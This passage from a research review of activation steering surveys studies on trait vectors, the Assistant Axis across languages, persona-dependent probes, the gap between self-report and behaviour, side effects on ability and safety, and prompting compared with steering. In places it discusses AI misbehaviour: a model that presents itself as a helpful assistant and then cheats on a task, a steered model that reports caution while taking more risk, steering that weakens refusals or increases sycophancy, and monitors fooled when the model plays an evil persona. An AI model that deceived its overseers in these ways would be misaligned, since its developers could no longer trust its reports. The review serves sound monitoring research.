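Drake and Eberstadt failed to repair a model trained on bad medical advice using a direction learned from insecure code. This is a problem for most of the methods described so far, which rely on the assumptions that a trait is one direction, that more of the direction gives more of the trait, and that adding two directions gives both traits. Feng and colleagues built their system for mixing personalities on these assumptions. If they hold, a developer can find a direction once, usually in English with the model answering as the Assistant, and then rely on it everywhere.

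### One vector for four tasks

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) gives counterexamples to two principles that Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024. The first, "intensity as scaling", is that a model represents a stronger presence of a concept, or more confidence in it, as a longer vector in the same direction. The second, "composition as addition", is that a model represents two concepts together by adding their vectors.

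Hewitt used gradient descent to train steering vectors for several writing tasks, such as answering in a negative tone. In the first experiment, a single vector steered for four different tasks when multiplied by four different numbers, and each strength steered for only its own task. In the second experiment, two vectors each steered for a different task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task.

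Later layers are not linear, so there is room for both results. As an illustration, let p be the size of a push along some direction, and suppose three simple neurons together compute

max(p − 1, 0) − 2 × max(p − 2, 0) + max(p − 3, 0)

Suppose some neurons in a layer together produce a value that is 0 until the strength of the push, p, reaches 1, rises to 1 at p = 2, and is back at 0 from p = 3 onwards. If the layer multiplies this value by a vector for gloomy writing, only a push of about 2 makes the model gloomy. Other neurons could produce a different effect at a push of about 5. Combining pushes along two directions can also have an effect that neither has alone. For example, a neuron that computes max(p₁ + p₂ − 1.5, 0) outputs 0 for a push of 1 along either direction, but 0.5 when both are applied.

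One objection to these trained vectors is that they are unnatural. Gradient descent can find strange inputs that a model would never receive in normal use, and their effects may reveal little about the concepts the model represents. Hewitt replies that the usual alternatives are no more natural. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also odd, and trained vectors steer better than mean differences while damaging the text less. Hewitt invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition rules out the counterexamples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

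The reply is stronger for steering than for measurement. A vector can steer well without being one the model uses, a problem that also arose with features and neurons. A mean-difference vector at least comes from activations the model produced while showing the trait, whereas Hewitt chose the training goals to break the two principles. The experiments therefore refute the idea that every direction must have a single meaning, but they don't show that mean-difference vectors change meaning at ordinary strengths. Hewitt also allows that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts.

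Results from earlier sections suggest that mean-difference vectors sometimes keep their meaning as their strength changes and sometimes don't. Feng and colleagues' vector for nervousness raised the score steadily as they increased its strength. But when Lu and colleagues pushed Llama away from the Assistant, it played an ordinary person at one strength and a mystic at a higher one, a change that a test at one strength would have missed.

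### Adding ordinary trait vectors

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran a larger test of addition in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They used the standard recipe to extract vectors for 53 traits from Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They called a trait "natural" if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added little, and "steerable" if the score started lower and steering raised it by about 10 points or more.

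They then took 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, such as sarcastic, angry and optimistic, and added every possible pair of vectors at the highest strength they had tried. They compared each trait's score with its best score when steered alone. The outcome depended on what kinds of trait were in the pair:

| | Number of pairs | Both traits stayed strong | One trait dominated | Both fell by more than 20 points |
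|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Only 64 of the 171 pairs of vectors combined as simple addition would predict. This figure probably understates how well addition works. The list includes opposites such as optimistic and sombre, and a model's inability to be both would not show that addition fails. Two full-strength vectors also usually add up to a longer vector than either one alone, so some pairs may have collapsed because the combined vector was too strong. Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same length, which would have shown how often this happens. Feng and colleagues had more success with combinations, but they tested a small number of personality traits.

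Zeng and colleagues also dispute the popular picture of a trait vector as a slider. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models, and the strongest steering raised them by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen and 2.4 in gpt-oss. These increases were small partly because the scores had little room to rise. The traits that moved most were exaggerated or undesirable ones, including hyperbole, rudeness and hallucination.

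One of their results is more encouraging for reuse, because a direction kept much of its meaning between two versions of gpt-oss-20b. The original model refused to write evil examples, so the researchers had none to average. They extracted a vector from an amoral fine-tuned version instead and added it to the original, whose score for evil reached 61.6 out of 100 at the best layer. The standard deviation was 44.4, so some replies must have been very evil and others hardly evil at all. In some of the replies that still ended in refusal, the model's written reasoning moved towards harmful content and then returned to its safety policy.

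### The Assistant Axis in 31 languages

Most researchers extract directions from English text, although people use chat models in many languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris computed a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. They used 30 of the original 275 roles and 50 of the 240 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol did the translations, and no native speaker checked them.

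The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. The axes from two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and those from two Swahili runs 0.886. If English and Swahili shared one axis, noise of that size would lower their measured similarity only to about 0.93 (the square root of 0.969 × 0.886), so most of the difference between their axes is real.

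Similarity rises with the amount of text available in a language. The researchers measured that amount by each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and found a correlation of 0.77 with similarity.

| Share of web pages | Number of languages | Average similarity to the English axis | Share of role-play responses fully in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 82.4% |
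| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 68.4% |
| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 37.9% |

The axis uses only responses that are fully in character, and the last column shows that Qwen gave far fewer of these in languages with little web text. This filtering did not explain the correlation, which was the same when the team kept every response. Similarity of vocabulary to English did not explain it either, after the team accounted for the amount of web text. The way Qwen splits words into tokens explained part of it. The correlation was also strong in Gemma 2 27B (0.83) but weaker in Llama 3.3 70B (0.48).

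The axes still have a good deal in common. The team used a tool to estimate which words each direction makes a model more likely to say. In 26 of the languages, the best match for the Assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies", which suits a character who gives advice.

Chinese is the main exception. It has plenty of web text, and Qwen's developers are Chinese, yet the Chinese axis has a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one. Its similarity to the other 29 axes averages 0.509, whereas those 29 average 0.785 with one another. The Chinese axis is also the longest, which means that the default persona and the role-played characters are unusually far apart in Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese persona may include an element of rule-following, since Qwen models avoid or falsely answer some politically sensitive questions in Chinese. If this guess is right, Chinese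 should stand out less in models from developers outside China.

### Using an English direction in other languages

Activation capping with the published English threshold would alter Qwen's ordinary behaviour in all 30 other languages, because the model's average default state lies below that threshold in each of them. The shift would be largest in the languages with the least web text.

A low projection could mean that Qwen is less like the Assistant in Swahili, or that the English axis doesn't accurately measure how Assistant-like the model is in Swahili. In the second case, the cap would push a well-behaved model for no reason. Yoo and colleagues measured where the default states lie but did not apply the cap, so their experiment doesn't show how much harm or good the push would do.

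The nine-language jailbreak experiment described earlier also tested ordinary steering, comparing the English axis with each language's own. By the dot-product formula given earlier, a push along the English axis moves the projection on another language's axis by the size of the push times the cosine similarity between the two axes. That is about three quarters of the push for an average language and just over a third for Swahili. One might therefore expect each language's own axis to work much better.

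The own-language axis had only a small advantage over the English axis. When the researchers steered away from the Assistant, it raised the rate of harmful help by 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. Steering in that direction raised the rate only slightly, which left little room for a difference. Steering towards the Assistant left far more room, but the own-language advantage was statistically clear at only one strength, where it was 1.8 points. At high strengths, the two axes reduced harmful help by similar amounts.

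So two directions can differ quite a lot numerically and still have nearly the same effect. This is reassuring for a developer who has only an English axis and wants to block this kind of jailbreak, but less so for capping and monitoring, because they depend on the exact value of a projection as well as on the general direction.

### The same trait under another persona

A model may also represent traits differently when it plays a character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares trait vectors extracted in the usual way with vectors extracted after prompting the model to adopt other personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the persona. These changes followed consistent patterns across traits and corresponded to differences in how the vectors steered the model and how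 well they worked as detectors.

This is a serious problem for monitoring persona drift. A developer would normally extract the vector from the default Assistant, then use it to detect or correct a model that has stopped being the Assistant. If the vector becomes less accurate as the model drifts, it works worst in the conversations where the developer needs it.

Another experiment suggests that the loss is only partial. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks and let them choose which to do. From these choices they computed how much the Assistant liked each task. They then trained a linear probe, which predicts a number from activations:

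predicted liking = w · h + b

The vector w is a direction for preference, and b is a constant. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with measured preferences at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

The researchers then prompted Gemma to play other personas, including an evil one. The evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, so a probe that had only memorised the Assistant's preferences should have scored about as low. The probe's predictions instead had a weak positive correlation (+0.24) with the evil persona's preferences. The probe normally scored harmless replies above harmful ones, but this order reversed when Gemma played the evil persona. A similar probe on a separate model that only encodes the text did not show this reversal, which suggests that the change was in how Gemma valued the replies.

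Steering gave a clearer result. Gilg and colleagues added the vector w to Gemma's activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. Averaged over six personas, Gemma chose a task about 95% of the time when w was added to its words and about 5% of the time when w was subtracted. So a vector learned only from the Assistant could control the choices of very different characters.

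But on open-ended questions, the same push seemed to make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian. It changed the Assistant's behaviour without making it measurably more evil. The vector seems to represent something like "what the current speaker wants", whether that is good or bad. A monitor that treated a high reading as a sign of good character would be wrong whenever the model was playing someone bad. Developers can check for this by testing each vector on the personas a model is likely to drift into, as well as on the Assistant.

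### What a model says about itself and what it does

Many persona tests rely on the model's description of itself. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same internal steering changes both a model's self-description and its behaviour. The study focused on risk-taking because psychologists have standard ways to measure it through both self-report and behaviour.

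The researchers measured behaviour with two gambling games. In one, the player turns over cards to win points until a losing card appears. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that is worth more as it grows but may burst. They measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and another about willingness to take risks. They steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and ran the games and questionnaires in separate conversations so that answers in one could not influence the other.

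The researchers built directions from four kinds of material. Two kinds described a person, either as a risk-taker or through Big Five traits that never mention risk. One of these two methods was the automated procedure that other researchers use for trait vectors. The third kind came from instructions for a particular game, such as an order to flip as many cards as possible. The fourth compared the model's activations in situations where it chose more or less risk, without using any description.

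The table gives the median effect of each kind, in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. The researchers counted an effect as real only if it was above 3.5.

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five descriptions | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
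| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |

Directions derived from descriptions of a person passed the 3.5 mark in 31 of 40 self-report tests but in none of 40 behaviour tests, and stronger steering did not help. A model steered with an ordinary trait vector may call itself a daredevil and still play the card game exactly as before. Directions derived from the model's own choices passed in all 16 behaviour tests but had weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires.

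Much of the effect that instructions had on behaviour in the card game came from a shortcut, because an order to flip as many cards as possible also encourages the model to give larger numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for surface features like this, the instructions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, while directions derived from the model's own choices kept 74%.

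Even those directions did not capture risk-taking in general. A direction from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. A developer who wants to make a model cautious may therefore need examples from each kind of decision.

The directions for behaviour and self-report were almost at right angles. Removing the part of a vector that it shared with the other group left 92% to 102% of the vector's effect. The researchers could therefore mix one vector of each kind and control self-report and behaviour separately. When both vectors pushed towards more risk, or both towards less, self-report and behaviour moved together in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so a steered model could report more caution while taking more risk.

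This also bears on Hewitt's second counterexample. When the researchers combined two vectors they had not trained to interfere with each other, the effects mostly added up as expected, at least in direction. Addition seems to be a useful approximation for some pairs, but a developer still has to test each pair.

The experiment covers one disposition in fairly small models, and it measures single decisions from the probabilities of possible answers. Agents that work through many steps may behave differently. But the result agrees with Fierro and Roger's finding that trait vectors changed a model's tone more easily than the content of its answers. Training may connect the two more tightly than steering does, since models fine-tuned on risky choices in an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues described themselves as risk-seeking.

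### The limits of asking "Who are you?"

Several results in earlier sections depend on what a model says about its identity, including those of the *Neuron Persona Library* and the test in which Lu and colleagues steered models away from the Assistant. The axis also depends partly on self-description, because the judge considered it when identifying full role-play.

The result from Kocielnik and colleagues shows that a change in self-description is weak evidence of a change in conduct, but it does not show that these tests fail, because the study did not cover questions about identity. A model that calls itself a smallpox virus might still give careful medical advice. It is more dangerous that a model might introduce itself as a helpful AI assistant and then cheat on the next task, because a developer who only asked the model who it was would see nothing wrong.

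The evidence for the Assistant Axis goes beyond identity questions, since steering along it also reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks. The neuron experiments don't have such evidence yet. The simplest way to get it would be to repeat the strongest pushes on tasks where the default Assistant and the new character should make different decisions, such as whether to report a mistake in a user's favour, and to score only the decision.

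## What steering costs in ability and safety

Steering can change the intended trait and still leave a model worse overall. The model might lose some mathematical ability, for example, or become more sycophantic when the developer only wanted it to stop making things up. Stronger steering usually makes these side effects worse, so a developer has to decide how much damage to accept.

### Why a push does damage

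A model's later layers learn to process the activations that earlier layers normally produce, which fill only a small part of activation space. Weak steering tends to keep activations near that region, but strong steering can move them outside it, so the later layers receive inputs unlike any they were trained on.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured the resulting trade-off in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They paired each prompt with two matching answers, one showing a trait and the other its opposite. They used the ratio of the two answers' probabilities to measure the model's preference for the trait, and the sum to measure whether it could still do the task. Suppose a model gives each answer a probability of 20%, and steering changes these to 9% and 1%. The ratio rises from 1 to 9, so the trait looks much stronger, but the sum falls from 40% to 10%. The model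 now writes something else 90% of the time. That could be nonsense or a good answer the researchers didn't think of, so the sum is only a rough measure of ability.

Preference rose steadily with small pushes and then levelled off. The sum was highest with almost no steering and fell as the push grew in either direction. LoRA and direct changes to the weights produced similarly shaped curves, so moving an intervention into the weights doesn't prevent this drop.

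Xu and colleagues' equations fit these curves well, but they assume that a normal region exists and that leaving it causes the damage. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) gives more direct evidence for this. It trains a second model on a language model's activations, then uses that model to move steered activations back towards the normal range. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, this improved the trade-off between how strongly the text expressed a concept and how fluent it was.

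Steering can also make a model overlook parts of its prompt. An attention head compares a query vector q from the current token with a key vector k from each earlier token, and pays more attention to tokens with a higher score:

score = (q · k) / √(length of the list q)

Adding a vector to the query q changes every token's attention score by an amount that depends on that token's key. Suppose a head scores the price of a pizza at 2 and a filler word at 0, so they get 88% and 12% of its attention. If steering lowers the first score by 1 and raises the second by 1, each gets 50%. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) reports a failure of this kind, in which a model steered towards seeking power said that a mathematics problem didn't give the price of the pizza, although it did.

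They developed a correction that removes the part of the steering vector most responsible for moving attention away from important tokens. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on unrelated tasks under several methods:

| | Instructions (IFBench) | Science (ARC) | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.2% | 66.3% | 70.5% | 75.2% |
| Mean-difference vector in the residual stream | 14.5% | 25.0% | 27.5% | 14.0% |
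| Vector added to queries | 11.5% | 34.2% | 38.3% | 22.5% |
| Vector added to queries, corrected | 25.0% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 66.6% |
| CAST, which steers only on certain inputs | 18.2% | 40.5% | 55.0% | 41.8% |
| SADI, which adapts the vector to the input | 15.5% | 48.8% | 58.8% | 58.6% |

Much of the damage was avoidable, since the corrected vector kept over 95% of the steering effect. But these results are close to worst cases, because Luo and colleagues steered every layer and chose the strength that steered best, regardless of the damage. They also demonstrated the attention mechanism only for vectors added to queries. Adding a vector to the residual stream changes the queries, keys and MLP outputs all at once, which makes the cause of any damage harder to isolate.

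The attention problem gets worse as the text gets longer. When Llama had to find a fact hidden in 16,000 tokens, it succeeded 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with the uncorrected query vector and 88.2% with the corrected one. The steering was only meant to make Llama put quotation marks around its answer, but the drop in accuracy is still a bad sign for controlling persona drift, which is mainly a problem in long conversations.

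Even weak steering can have side effects. Trait vectors often overlap, as Feng and colleagues found with nervousness and carelessness, and a developer may not know everything a vector contains.

### Choosing a strength under a limit

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, asks how much steering can change a model's behaviour within a fixed loss of ability. The study covers four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Raj computed an ordinary mean-difference vector for each behaviour and chose the layer where it worked best. Raj then tried a range of strengths in both directions and measured accuracy on tests of knowledge (MMLU), science (ARC) and common sense (HellaSwag).

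A strength qualified only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit on all three tests. For example, a measured loss of half a point with an interval from −1.8 to +0.8 passes a limit of 3 points but fails a limit of 1. Raj took the qualifying strength with the largest effect on behaviour, fixed it, and repeated both kinds of test on new questions. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 cases:

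| Allowed loss of accuracy | Cases where any steering qualified | Of these, passed both tests on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Most failures at the strictest limit concerned ability, since 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour as intended. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because with about 1,500 questions per test, an interval can extend past a one-point limit by chance even when the model has lost no ability.

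Raj also checked whether the change in behaviour came from the trait vector or from disturbing the model in general. Across 109 settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on average, and neither did vectors computed from the same examples after randomly swapping which answer counted as showing the behaviour. In the strictest comparison, Raj scaled random vectors until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did, and their average effect was still close to zero. General disturbance therefore explains almost none of the change, which is good evidence that the vectors carry information about the behaviour.

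Steering evidently affects more than the persona. At the settings chosen under the three-point limit, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, a mathematics test that played no part in the selection. Perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, rose by 6.6% on ordinary text. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average is large enough to worry about. GSM8K requires several steps of written working, whereas the three protected tests only require a choice between given answers. The loss could therefore come from either the subject or the format, but in both cases a limit protects only the abilities that the developer measures.

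### Forecasting side effects

Testing every ability and behaviour after each change takes a lot of work. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tried to predict the side effects before steering. To check their predictions, they first measured how steering each of 67 behaviours, from conciseness to the detection of harmful intent, affected the others in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They generated about 128,000 steered responses per model, and an LLM judge scored each response for every behaviour on a scale from 1 to 4.

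Between a third and a half of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. The typical side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with 0.007 for random directions, and the strongest changed it by more than a point. A single pattern, in which steering tended to make a model either more expansive, with more initiative and explanation, or more terse, explained about 64% of the variation. Changes in response length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects.

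Developers often check the cosine similarity between two steering directions to see whether one will affect the other. This measure predicted side effects poorly, explaining at most 19% of their variation, or 23% with the best variant. One reason is that cosine similarity is the same whichever direction is used for steering, while the side effects often differ. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant. A low similarity to the refusal direction was no evidence that a vector would not affect refusals. This matters because several groups have found that steering for harmless purposes can weaken refusals.

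Ong and colleagues' forecast uses only the steering vector and between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary responses from the unsteered model. From these responses they learn a matrix W, which predicts the activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer. They also train a linear probe r for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the later activations. For a steering vector v, the forecast is

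predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

Suppose the vector for thoroughness becomes (1, 0.5) at the later layer and the probe for uncertainty is (0.4, 0.2). The forecast is their dot product, 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so steering toward thoroughness should increase uncertainty. If the vector for uncertainty becomes (−1, 0.5) and the probe for thoroughness is (0.6, 0.2), the forecast is −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5, so steering toward uncertainty should decrease thoroughness. The method can predict opposite effects in the two directions because it uses one vector to cause a behaviour and another to recognise it.

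For the 10% of side effects that it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less good at predicting size. How much each behaviour usually moves when other behaviours are steered was a better predictor of size, but finding this out requires the resource-intensive measurements. The correlation between the predicted and actual order of side effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, even though the researchers had left out behaviours that their probes couldn't recognise reliably. These forecasts could help a developer decide what to test first, but they are too inaccurate to replace the tests.

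### Side effects on safety

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects on safety. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or suppress refusals, the last as a test of how robust the safeguards are. They compared five steering methods and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Before testing, they discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much.

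Social behaviours were the most vulnerable to steering, deteriorating by up to 76%. This group covers sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Suppressing refusals often made the models more sycophantic, and it lowered scores for commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions by up to 25% towards the right in one model and 28% towards the left in another. Steering against bias reduced it only slightly and sometimes changed how often the models hallucinated.

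These are the extremes, and the average side effect was above 10% for social behaviours and moral or political judgement in Llama, and about 5% in the other two models. But the sensitive behaviours matter most for a default persona. None of these experiments involved steering along the Assistant Axis, so they don't show whether steering towards the Assistant would have the same effects.

Siu and colleagues found that reasoning changed by less than 2%, while Luo and colleagues found a collapse. Limits on steering strength probably explain much of the difference. Siu and colleagues discarded disruptive settings, and side effects often more than doubled when they kept them. Their reasoning tests were also mostly multiple-choice.

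Steering only when the input resembled the target cases reduced the side effects but didn't remove them. Llama still became much more biased and less moral when steered not to contradict its source text. For bias, the condition worked poorly because test questions looked too much like ordinary requests and triggered the steering when they shouldn't have. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition may cause the side effects, since a model that stores many concepts in overlapping directions can't change one without affecting others. This would explain why the same intervention affected each model differently.

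### Steered writers and graders

In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) tested trait vectors in a realistic use, writing and grading short school answers. They steered Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b towards and away from seven traits, including evil, humorous, optimistic and sycophantic. Each model answered ten questions from English and science exams for pupils in grades 8 to 10. GPT-5.2 marked the answers with the official rubrics, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 1.

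Steering mostly lowered the marks. Steering towards humour lowered Qwen3-4B's marks by 0.42, and steering towards evil lowered gpt-oss-20b's by 0.44, both large losses on this scale. In Qwen3-4B, steering away from each of the seven traits also lowered the marks, so even the vectors for "serious" and "factual" made the answers worse. If the vectors changed only style, steering in at least one direction should usually be harmless. The steered answers contained invented evidence, contradictions and leaked planning notes.

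English answers suffered more than science answers, probably because interpreting a story leaves more room for a trait to affect the content than explaining a cell membrane does. The average effect on English answers was 3.7 times as large as on science answers in Qwen3-4B and 11 times as large in Qwen3-32B. The second ratio is less meaningful because the effect on science was close to zero and no trait had a significant overall effect on that model.

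The researchers then steered the models as graders. Each model marked 4,500 answers without steering and under 14 steered settings. Graders steered towards evil or impoliteness were generally harsher, and those steered towards good or optimism were more lenient. The changes were at most 0.03 in the two Qwen models. In gpt-oss-20b, steering away from evil raised the average mark from 0.525 by 0.233, while steering away from hallucination lowered it by 0.101. Lenient marking could hide the fact that a pupil hasn't understood the material. The change was similar for all kinds of simulated pupil, which makes it easier to correct. Wu and Henriksson recommend checking a steered grader against human-marked answers before using it.

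The researchers suggest that gpt-oss-20b may be more sensitive because it is a mixture-of-experts model, but the evidence is weak because they tested only one such model. They also multiplied every vector by 2 without adjusting for its length or the length of the model's activations, so they may simply have steered gpt-oss-20b more strongly.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

Researchers mostly evaluate steering with multiple-choice questions, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. These tests are easy to run and score, but they can make steering look more effective and less harmful than it is.

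In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that a vector can steer a model towards an answer's letter instead of its meaning. They used multiple-choice questions about whether some conduct is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built the vectors with A always meaning taboo, B normal and C expected, then rearranged the answers without changing the vectors. If a vector for "expected" carries the meaning, it should favour A once A stands for "expected". Across four models, the vectors affected the original letters more than the original meanings in all five rearrangements. In two of them, the effect on the meanings was negative. When X, Y and Z replaced A, B and C, the effect moved to the corresponding new letters.

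On another dataset about social norms, however, the vectors followed the meaning of the answers more than their letters. The letter effect also appeared mainly in later layers, so it may matter less for the middle-layer steering that most persona studies use. But a developer who tests only one order of the answers can't tell whether a vector is following the letter or the meaning.

Written answers can also give a different result from multiple choice. Raj took vectors that had passed the three-point limit and had the steered models answer 24 open questions for each behaviour. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour:

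| | Steered away from the behaviour | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination made the models hallucinate slightly more, perhaps because any steering made them less reliable. In 12 of 288 comparisons, at least one answer hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens. Raj left these comparisons out of the scores, so the scores miss some of the worst failures. A multiple-choice test can't detect an answer that never ends, because the model only has to pick an option.

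### The small measured cost of capping

By comparison, activation capping seems to do little harm to ability. Lu and colleagues found no overall loss on their four benchmarks. This may be because capping raises a low projection only to a value typical of the default Assistant, so it is less likely than a large constant push to take the model outside its normal range. But steering only under certain conditions doesn't by itself prevent a loss of ability. CAST, which steers only on certain inputs, still cut Llama's mathematics score from 75.2% to 41.8% in Luo and colleagues' tests.

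The benchmarks may also understate how much capping reduces ability, because they consist mostly of bounded, practical requests that keep a model near the Assistant end of the axis anyway. Capping is more likely to hurt performance on tasks that should take the model away from its default, such as writing in an unusual literary voice. Lu and colleagues call their set of benchmarks limited, and it included no creative writing or long agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps.

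An art project gives some idea of what could go wrong in long fiction. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, had Llama 3.2 3B continue a sea story from its own output for hundreds of passages. They steered it between calm and storm to follow the course of Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. An LLM judge classed passages as degenerate if they were incoherent, drifted away from the story or lapsed into the voice of an AI assistant:

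| | Degenerate passages | Correlation with the intended storminess |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | little or none |
| Instructions in the prompt | 44% | 0.36 |
| Constant steering | 65% | 0.80 |
| Several steered candidates, keeping the closest | 58% | 0.96 |

The last correlation is inflated because the same probe chose the passages and scored them. When the artist rated a shuffled sample, the correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.29 for prompting. Steering therefore gave much better control than prompting, but produced more bad text. The assistant's voice appeared almost only under steering, in one case as a refusal followed by a suicide hotline number. A cap that deliberately pushes the model towards the Assistant might interrupt fiction this way more often, although a 3B model steered between kinds of weather is only a loose comparison.

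Damage can also build up when a model works from its own earlier output. When the story's next passage was generated without steering, it was clean 82% of the time after ten clean passages, but only 28% of the time after ten degenerate ones. A coding agent also depends on its earlier work, so if capping caused a small error at one step, later steps might repeat or compound it. A benchmark of separate questions would not show this.

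## How internal edits compare with instructions

Prompts are easy to write, so steering a model or editing its weights is worth the extra effort only if it controls the model better, does less damage, or is harder to undo.

### Prompts against steering vectors

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of two layers in each model, the researchers took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and Gemma generated 72 ordinary responses for contrast. The researchers used these examples to find directions for every steering method except the sparse autoencoder. For prompting, they put an instruction about the concept, written by a language model, before the user's request.

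Each method then had to bring the concept into answers to ten everyday requests. Wu and colleagues used five of the requests to choose the steering strength and the other five for the test. An LLM judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for addressing the request and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

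An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the whole score is zero, so a model that talks fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge while ignoring the question gets nothing. The average scores over the two layers were:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Best trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
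| Mean-difference vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting worked much better in the larger model than in the smaller one, but mean-difference steering did not improve. The mean-difference vectors were still excellent at detecting concepts. Given one text with a concept and one without, they ranked the right text higher about 94% of the time, slightly more often than a language model that Wu and colleagues asked to detect the concept. A developer could therefore reasonably use a vector to monitor a model and a prompt to change its behaviour.

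The test is only loosely related to personas. Many of the feature labels describe particular words or topics, and it is easier to prompt a model to talk about a bridge than to show good judgement. None of the requests contradicted the prompt, so the test also didn't cover the situation where prompts are weakest.

The sparse autoencoder result may partly reflect bad labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled the features with a supervised procedure, the features performed nearly as well as the LoRA reference. The mean-difference result is also out of date, because newer ways of training an intervention have closed the gap with prompting.

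### Copying what a prompt does

A prompt also changes behaviour by changing activations, since the model has no other way to use it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured these changes and trained an intervention to reproduce them. They had a model answer a question with a steering prompt, then fed the same answer back to the model without the prompt. At each token,

effect of the prompt = (activation with the prompt) − (activation without it)

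The answer is identical in both runs, so the difference between them comes from the prompt. This difference varied widely from token to token. A prompt for sycophancy had a strong effect at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could become more or less flattering, but hardly any effect on many other tokens. Ordinary steering, by contrast, adds the same vector to every token.

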